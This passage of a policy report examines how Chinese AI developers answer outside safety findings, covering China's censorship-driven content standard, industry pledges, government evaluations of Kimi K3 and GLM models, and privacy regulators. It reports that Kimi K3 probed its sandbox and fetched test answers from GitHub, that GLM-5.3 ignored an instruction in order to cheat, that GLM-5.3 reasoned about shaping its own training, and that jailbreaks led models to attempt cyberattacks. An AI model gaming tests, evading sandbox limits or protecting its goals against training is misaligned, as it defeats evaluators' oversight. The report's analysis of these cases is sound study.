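| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The standard's main text sets the 90% mark. The other two pass marks and the bank sizes are in an appendix of reference methods, so developers may have more room to depart from them.

Developers' question banks need at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the politics and discrimination categories, but only 20 for each of the other risks. Developers also need a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight political and values risks.

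The 90% mark applies to the model's output before filtering, so a developer whose model fails can't pass by adding a stricter filter and has to train the model differently. This may help explain why Naseh and colleagues found so much censorship in the downloaded copy of R1. R1 is older than the standard, but the standard builds on a February 2024 technical document that DeepSeek would have known about when it trained R1.

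The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that refuses too many of these fails this test, and one that answers critically risks failing the first test for harming the national image. The safest result for the developer is a fluent answer that repeats the official view. Researchers have seen Qwen models move from refusing towards steering, which is consistent with this incentive, but they have not shown that the standard caused the change.

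Developers must also repeat their own assessment after every important update, so a company that retrains its model in response to an outside report may have to run all these tests again. Acting on a report takes much less work if the company can deal with it by adding a word to the keyword library, which it can do in minutes.

The standard requires companies to provide at least one working complaint channel, such as telephone, email or a chat window, and to set a time limit for handling complaints. Assessors check the channel and compare the company's records with its own time limits. They also check that monitoring staff collect and analyse complaints from third parties, so a company that follows the standard already has staff whose job includes reading what outsiders send.

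### One chatbot and two reports

Suppose a Chinese company's chatbot tells a user that the army killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989, and the user reports the answer through a form in the app. The company must handle the complaint and tell the user the outcome within its published time limit. It must also stop the chatbot from giving the answer, correct the model and report to the authorities. An engineer could block the answer with a keyword filter the same day and retrain the model later.

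A week later, a researcher in Toronto asks the same chatbot the same question 100 times. It refuses to answer every time, and the researcher complains to the company that it is suppressing a well-documented fact. In real cases, chatbots can do worse than refuse. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation, found in *Controlling information in the age of AI* that Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation".

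Article 14 does not require the company to act on the researcher's report, because a refusal is not illegal content. Restoring the old answer would bring back content that the company had just removed and reported.

| | User in Chengdu | Researcher in Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The chatbot gave a forbidden political answer | The chatbot suppresses a political fact |
| Must the company change the answer? | Yes, under Article 14 | No, and doing so on the mainland service would break Article 4 |
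| Must it report to the authorities? | Yes | No |
| Must it reply? | Yes, under Article 15 | Arguable |
| Cheapest response | Block a keyword | Do nothing |

Article 15 of the Interim Measures refers to complaints from "the public" without saying where they must be, so the researcher could argue that the company owes a reply. The company could answer that the Measures cover only services for people in mainland China. Even if the researcher won this argument, the company could satisfy the article by replying that the behaviour is intended.

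The researcher could also cite Article 4's accuracy requirement, but this argument is weak because the article only requires providers to take effective measures towards accuracy, while it prohibits certain content outright.

But the legal conflict may exist only within China. The Interim Measures, as written, do not apply to a separate version for users abroad, so the researcher can ask for the fact there without asking anyone to break them. A developer that keeps most of the censorship outside the model, as Alibaba seems to have done with QwQ-32B, could leave that censorship out of a foreign version. The company might still refuse, since a second version costs money and officials might object to it under other laws. A foreign auditor should therefore ask a company that cites Chinese law which service it means.

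An auditor may also lose access before finishing. The standard tells developers to announce and apply a rule that suspends service to people who enter "illegal or unhealthy information" repeatedly or a certain number of times in one day. Software enforcing that rule would treat a bias audit made up of hundreds of sensitive questions as the same behavior.

### The reported instruction not to talk to the media

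In February 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval, citing one unnamed person "familiar with Chinese official thinking". The claim was a single sentence at the end of a long article about DeepSeek's next model. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn printed the article on 27 February. Reuters did not say which agency gave the instruction or when, and no later report is known to have confirmed it.

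If the report is right, DeepSeek's staff may not be allowed to comment to journalists, so their silence is almost no evidence of whether its engineers read a finding, agreed with it or fixed the problem. If the instruction was still in force, this could apply to the unanswered requests from The Washington Post about insecure code in 2025 and from Semafor about censorship in 2026.

An instruction to avoid the press is a poorer explanation for DeepSeek's silence in January 2025. NewsGuard and Reuters asked for comment about a month before Reuters published its story about the instruction, perhaps before it was given. Reuters also reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had not spoken to any media since July 2024, when few people outside China had heard of the company, so an order to avoid the press may have changed little.

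The instruction, as reported, covers the media but not researchers. CERT/CC published DeepSeek's answer about the two jailbreaks, which is dated 27 March 2025, a month after the story. Either the instruction did not cover technical bodies or somebody approved the reply. Someone who reports a problem directly to DeepSeek therefore has a better chance of an answer than a journalist who asks about it.

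Other Chinese developers do talk to journalists, as Moonshot did when the BBC asked about the Mindgard jailbreaks. But a reporter who covers Chinese technology told the Columbia Journalism Review that there is "a lot of reluctance, fear, and nervousness" about talking to the media. Foreign outlets also have very few reporters in China, so many requests for comment come from strangers abroad, and an employee who ignores one may be protecting their job.

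### What the content rules cannot explain

The content rules could explain why developers act on some findings about a model's answers and ignore others. A company would fix what the rules require it to fix, and leave alone what the law forbids it to change or does not mention. This explanation fits political answers well but jailbreaks poorly, because the rules cover much of what jailbreaks produce.

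The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention weapons or malicious software, but it includes promoting terrorism and violence, endangering someone's health, and any other content that laws prohibit. Instructions for a bomb would very probably fall under at least one of these. Article 14 would then require the company to stop them and retrain the model, as it does for a forbidden answer about 1989. The old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which suggests that legal duty alone does not decide what gets fixed.

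What the standard measures may be part of the answer. It requires developers to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that "obviously induce" illegal content. A model like V4-Pro, which refused harmful requests only when they were direct, could do very well on a bank of plain questions. The standard also requires developers to monitor inputs for "adversarial attacks", a term that could include jailbreaks, but it sets no pass mark for resisting them. Assessors look for a monitoring system and its logs.

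The 90% mark also lets a model pass after giving unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 test questions. That may be reasonable for insults or copyright, where a single bad answer does limited harm, but it is a poor standard for weapons, since an attacker can keep asking until the model answers.

Official priorities probably also affect how developers respond to outside reports. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. If a model gives a forbidden answer about a Chinese leader, a screenshot could spread and embarrass the company in front of the officials who register its models. Those officials would probably never learn that a model gave bomb-making instructions to an American tester through the API.

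One could test this by trying the same jailbreak on forbidden political questions, in Chinese, through the same hosted service. If it worked for weapons but not for politics, the company could evidently block it and had chosen to do so only for politics. If it worked for both, the more likely explanation would be that jailbreaks are hard to stop whatever the law requires.

Article 4 requires providers to prevent discrimination by region, ethnicity and faith while they design and train a model, so CrowdStrike's finding about code for Tibet concerns something that DeepSeek must prevent under Chinese law. A researcher could send the result to DeepSeek as a complaint under Chinese rules without mentioning censorship. A researcher could also complain to the developer of the model that mislabelled Liu Xiaobo, because the rules prohibit false information. Nobody is known to have sent either complaint.

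### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's AI policy documents cover weapons more than its binding rules do. On 15 September 2025 TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer report that it warns of extremists learning about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and recommends keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training.

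The framework is not binding, though Sheehan and Singer expect parts of it to become standards quickly. TC260 published a draft plan for turning the first version into standards within four months.

The upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework encourages outside reports only in general terms. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists public complaint channels and shared risk databases among the framework's recommendations. Neither is a procedure for a researcher who has found a jailbreak. A complaint channel suits a user reporting one bad answer, but a researcher with a method that works on thousands of questions needs someone who can reproduce it and discuss when to publish.

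The framework offers even less advice on open weights. It warns that flaws in a base model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could train malicious versions. Its only remedy, as Sheehan and Singer quote it, is to strengthen the assessment of how such flaws spread. They call this unsatisfying. A shared database could do more, because it would alert the many companies running copies of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models to jailbreaks that the developer cannot patch for them.

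### Voluntary commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent and DeepSeek (misnamed "DeepQuest" in the English translation), but not Moonshot. The signatories promised to appoint someone responsible for safety, to have specialists attack their models before each release or update, and to take appropriate safety measures when they release open models.

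The six commitments do not mention receiving reports from outsiders. In the closest one, companies promise to test their infrastructure regularly and "identify and report security vulnerabilities", but this concerns their own testing and does not specify who receives the reports. The signatories also accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the commitments provide no way for stakeholders to exercise it.

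An expanded version followed at a Shanghai conference in July 2025. It adds promises to guard against misuse in high-risk situations and to share experience internationally, according to the text reprinted by Secrss, a Chinese security news site. It also has no channel for outsiders to report findings, although CAICT, which led the drafting, opened its database for AI flaws five months later.

The pledge to test models before release is still useful to outsiders because they can hold companies to it. DeepSeek had signed it more than a year before FAR.AI tested V4-Pro. The pledge requires companies to test their models, but it doesn't require the models to pass.

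DeepSeek does not publish the results of its own tests, so outside researchers can't know whether a finding is new to the company. They may spend weeks documenting a problem that its engineers have already found. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reports, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the company has tested its models internally for frontier risks, meaning the most serious dangers of advanced AI. The lack of published results is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek runs no tests.

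Z.ai has acted more visibly. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it used the two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. This partly fulfils the promise about open models, but the company made the decision itself, and no outside report is known to have prompted it.

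The Chinese pledges don't include an information-sharing agreement like the one among American developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about exploitable flaws in their models, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). If a researcher reports a jailbreak to one member, the others could learn of it too, but the agreement covers only national-security and public-safety risks.

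Z.ai, under its Chinese name Zhipu, was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Others, including the Shanghai developer MiniMax, had joined by February 2025 (MLex, 2025). The commitments include giving outsiders incentives to find and report flaws, which is missing from all the Chinese pledges. Two years after Zhipu signed, the Future of Life Institute could not find a public bug bounty at the company. A bounty is only one possible incentive, and Z.ai may reward finders privately, but a researcher deciding whether to contact it would have no way of knowing.

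## Replies to outside evaluators and foreign regulators

For its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute sent developers a questionnaire about matters they seldom publish, such as their plans for emergencies. Z.ai, the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, was the only Chinese company to answer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also answered, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral did not.

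Seven of the 13 developers in the December 2025 edition of Stanford's transparency index wrote their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM (2025). The index's staff wrote the reports for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

Alibaba and DeepSeek contributed to neither the Future of Life Institute's index nor Stanford's, and neither did one French and one American company. Anthropic earned the highest grade in the institute's index but sent Stanford no report, so a missing submission is weak evidence that a company neglects safety. Neither index covers Moonshot, so it had nothing to answer.

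Developers also have little to gain by answering. On a scale that runs to 4.3, the institute's reviewers gave Z.ai 0.88 with its answers and Alibaba Cloud 0.87 without any. DeepSeek got 0.47. An honest answer can even hurt a company. Z.ai had to admit that it had commissioned no independent organisation to test its best model for dangerous capabilities before release. The four Western companies that answered had all commissioned such tests.

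### What Z.ai said about incidents

The Future of Life Institute listed five parts of an emergency response and asked which of them each company had in place. Z.ai selected all five:

- It can return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and has tested this in the past year.
- It can quickly tighten safeguards or switch off a capability such as web browsing, and has tested this too.
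- It has held at least one full live drill in the past year.
- It has a written plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.
- It has 24-hour contacts at government agencies for particular risks, such as biology or cyberattacks.

OpenAI described its arrangements in its own words, and Anthropic referred the institute to its published documents. Z.ai provided no documents, so outsiders cannot check its answers. If its answers are accurate, Z.ai could act on a serious outside report about its hosted service the same day, by withdrawing the model or restricting the feature at fault.

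None of the five parts concerns the person who reports a problem. In answer to another question, Z.ai said it has a written policy of notifying a regulator about models whose risks it judges unacceptable. It did not choose the option that added a public statement. Chinese law on software flaws also emphasizes notifying regulators.

Z.ai's safety team, the Safety Center, has at least ten technical staff, who work on preventing jailbreaks and on filters for the hosted service. A jailbreak report would presumably go to them. The company has not published a safety framework. It says it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but has not published it because the field is changing quickly and much is uncertain.

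### Two tests of Kimi K3

Evaluators often need nothing from the developer to test a model and publish the results. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart CAISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published their findings on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch. They concluded in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model was well behind the best American ones but ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for such work. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting attacks.

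One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. In another test, the institutes gave it 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

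The assessment does not mention any involvement by Moonshot or any reply from it. The weights were not yet public, so the institutes probably used a hosted version, and they wrote that the hosting setup limited which tests they could run. Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July, which left it four days to respond to the finding about safeguards before it released copies it could no longer change. There is no sign that it did, although four days is too short for much retraining.

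Most of the assessment measured how capable the model was, which left Moonshot only the weak safeguards to fix. In October, Moonshot said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That would reduce the danger the institutes had described, but Moonshot is not known to have linked the change to the assessment, and other developers' warnings about hacking ability could equally have prompted it.

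In early August the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment. According to Ticong's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026), Frontier was testing the model on defensive security tasks and expected it to have no internet access. Kimi K3 probed its surroundings, found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the test's official files and searched them for the answers.

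"Escape" overstates what happened, because the network settings allowed connections to GitHub. Frontier had built the environment with Inspect, a free testing tool from AISI, and described the open connection as a leak. AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users of Inspect must configure it themselves. The dispute does not change Frontier's finding that Kimi K3 looked up answers it was supposed to work out. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) mentions similar incidents at the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

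The Standard reported that Moonshot did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters, which may mean only that the reporter waited a few hours. AISI publicly defended its tool, but Moonshot is not known to have said anything. It does not refuse all comment, since it answered the BBC about the Mindgard jailbreaks a few weeks earlier.

### Tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it on 8 July. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and its safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused when asked to build working attacks step by step, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. AISI tested the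 model separately and put it four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking ability.

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, and it says it did not use Z.ai's API. Z.ai therefore could not have noticed or blocked the test, and it helped only through what it had published for everyone, such as recommended settings. CAISI warns that results on the API might differ, especially for safeguards, so the assessment does not show whether Z.ai's hosted service would have refused more requests.

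In CAISI's assessment, none of the 31 publicly available attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 while the model worked as an agent. Z.ai could have quoted this result to customers, but it is not known to have commented on the assessment.

Five weeks later Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but withheld its weights for two weeks. The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

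CAISI's findings could have contributed to these changes, but Z.ai's own measurements are enough to explain them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same collection of Chrome flaws, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai also had vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it released the weights, though subscribers could already use the model by then. This was more outside testing than Z.ai had reported to the Future of Life Institute a few months earlier.

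The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3's released weights on 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Of Z.ai's new safeguards, only the refusal training could have protected a downloaded copy. In a separate test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did to get the right answer. Z.ai had tried to train the model not to take such shortcuts, and Irregular's result was evidence that this training had not fully succeeded.

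Anthropic, a competitor, published results on GLM-5.3 in September. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the model built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 built by Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own restricted model. Anthropic's researchers also altered a copy of GLM-5.3 so that it refused fewer requests but still did most ordinary tasks well.

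In October, the safety lab Apollo Research (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, and Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. No reply from Z.ai is known. The company might well be receptive, because it told the Future of Life Institute that models should reason in ways people can understand and that developers should avoid training that encourages models to hide their reasoning.

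Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's tests, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. A month later, Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 without saying when it would release the weights.

| Evaluation (2026) | Known help from the developer | Known comment | What the developer did later |
|---|---|---|---|
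| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3, July | None | None | Kept cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training |
| Frontier Security, Kimi K3, August | None | No immediate reply to Reuters | As above |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July | Only its public settings | None | Added safeguards to GLM-5.3 and delayed its weights |
| Irregular, GLM-5.3, October | None | No immediate reply to the press | Held back GLM-5.4's weights |
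| Apollo Research, GLM-5.3, October | None | None | As above |

The last column lists later events, and no developer has said that an evaluation caused them. The table is also a poor measure of how willing Moonshot and Z.ai are to answer, because there is no public evidence that any of these evaluators sent either company a question before publishing.

### Italy and South Korea

Privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea questioned DeepSeek directly in early 2025. Both could restrict its service if the answers were unsatisfactory.

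On 28 January, Italy's Garante wrote to DeepSeek asking about its collection and storage of personal data, what data it had used to train its models, and how it had informed people whose data came from the web. It gave DeepSeek 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied in two days that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this reply wholly insufficient. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

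DeepSeek's legal argument was weak. EU privacy law also covers companies based elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU, and Italians had been downloading the app from the ordinary app stores. The app had disappeared from those stores by the time the Garante issued its order.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent its questions on 31 January, the day after the Italian order, and DeepSeek responded very differently. On 10 February it appointed a representative in South Korea. It acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law when it launched its service worldwide, and it promised to cooperate. On 15 February it suspended new downloads of the app on the commission's advice, though existing users could keep using it.

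On 24 April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. Text that users had typed went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek told the commission that it had stopped sending this text on 10 April. During the inquiry it also revised its privacy policy for Korean users and gave them a way to keep their conversations out of training. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the text it had already transferred.

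| 2025 | Italy | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's questions | 28 January | 31 January |
| DeepSeek's first known response | 30 January, denying that the law applied | 10 February, appointing a representative |
| Restriction | 30 January, by order | 15 February, by agreement |
| Known changes to data handling | None during the Garante's inquiry | Transfers of typed text stopped, policy revised, opt-out added |
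| End of restriction | Not known | 28 April, when downloads resumed |

The Korean case took 87 days from the first questions to the return of the app. No outside report about DeepSeek's models is known to have led to answers as detailed or a list of changes as clear as in that case.

### Why regulators got more

Regulators' legal power is the obvious explanation for the difference in replies, and DeepSeek's conduct in late January 2025 supports it. NewsGuard emailed the company on 28 January and had received no reply by the next day. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, wrote on the same day as NewsGuard and received a reply on 30 January. Both messages arrived around Lunar New Year, so the holiday does not explain the difference. However, NewsGuard waited only a day before publishing, which limits the comparison.

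The powers of Italy's Garante did not make DeepSeek cooperate. South Korea had similar powers and got a much better response, perhaps because DeepSeek had just seen the consequences of its answer to Italy. Access to the market probably mattered as much as the law. A company that wants its app back in a country's app stores has a reason to keep talking to the regulator, and an outside evaluator can't offer a similar incentive.

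Market access may also explain why Z.ai fills in questionnaires. It sells coding subscriptions to programmers abroad and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so foreign customers and investors may read what it says about safety. Alibaba does not fit this explanation, because it also sells computing services around the world but did not answer. It may have concluded that a detailed public answer carried more legal risk than not answering.

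Language is unlikely to decide whether a company replies, though it could be an obstacle for one with few people who write English confidently. DeepSeek wrote to Johann Rehberger and CERT/CC, and Alibaba runs its bounty in English. Z.ai has an advantage because Zixuan Li, who manages its global partnerships, studied AI safety at MIT and gave a long interview in English for ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook*.

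Distrust of American institutions could explain why DeepSeek worked with Korean officials while no Chinese developer is known to have commented on CAISI's tests. CAISI is part of the US government, so a Chinese company that helped it might have to explain itself at home. But other American organizations have received answers. CERT/CC got a reasoned reply, and Z.ai answered a survey from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, despite facing US allegations of military ties, which it denies.

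A small staff is a plausible reason for missing emails, but it doesn't explain who answered the survey. Z.ai took part with a safety team that may number little more than ten, while Alibaba, with far more people, did not. DeepSeek reportedly had no press staff in January 2025, but it answered the Garante within two days with a short, dismissive reply that would have taken a lawyer perhaps an afternoon. It also did the much larger amount of work that the South Korean inquiry required.

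These explanations are hard to separate because the regulators and evaluators also asked for different things. Lawyers and a few engineers can revise a privacy policy or stop a data transfer, but making GLM-5.3 refuse to build attacks would require new training. The regulators also sent specific questions to the company, while the evaluators seem mostly to have published their findings without following up.

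Another Italian case is a fairer comparison, because a regulator with legal powers was acting on a complaint about what a model writes. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened proceedings against DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent facts. DeepSeek did not repeat its claim that it was outside Italian authorities' jurisdiction. It offered binding commitments, chiefly to make the warnings clearer, and the authority accepted them and closed the case around the end of the year. Even for a regulator, DeepSeek mainly changed the notice users see, which it could do without retraining the model.
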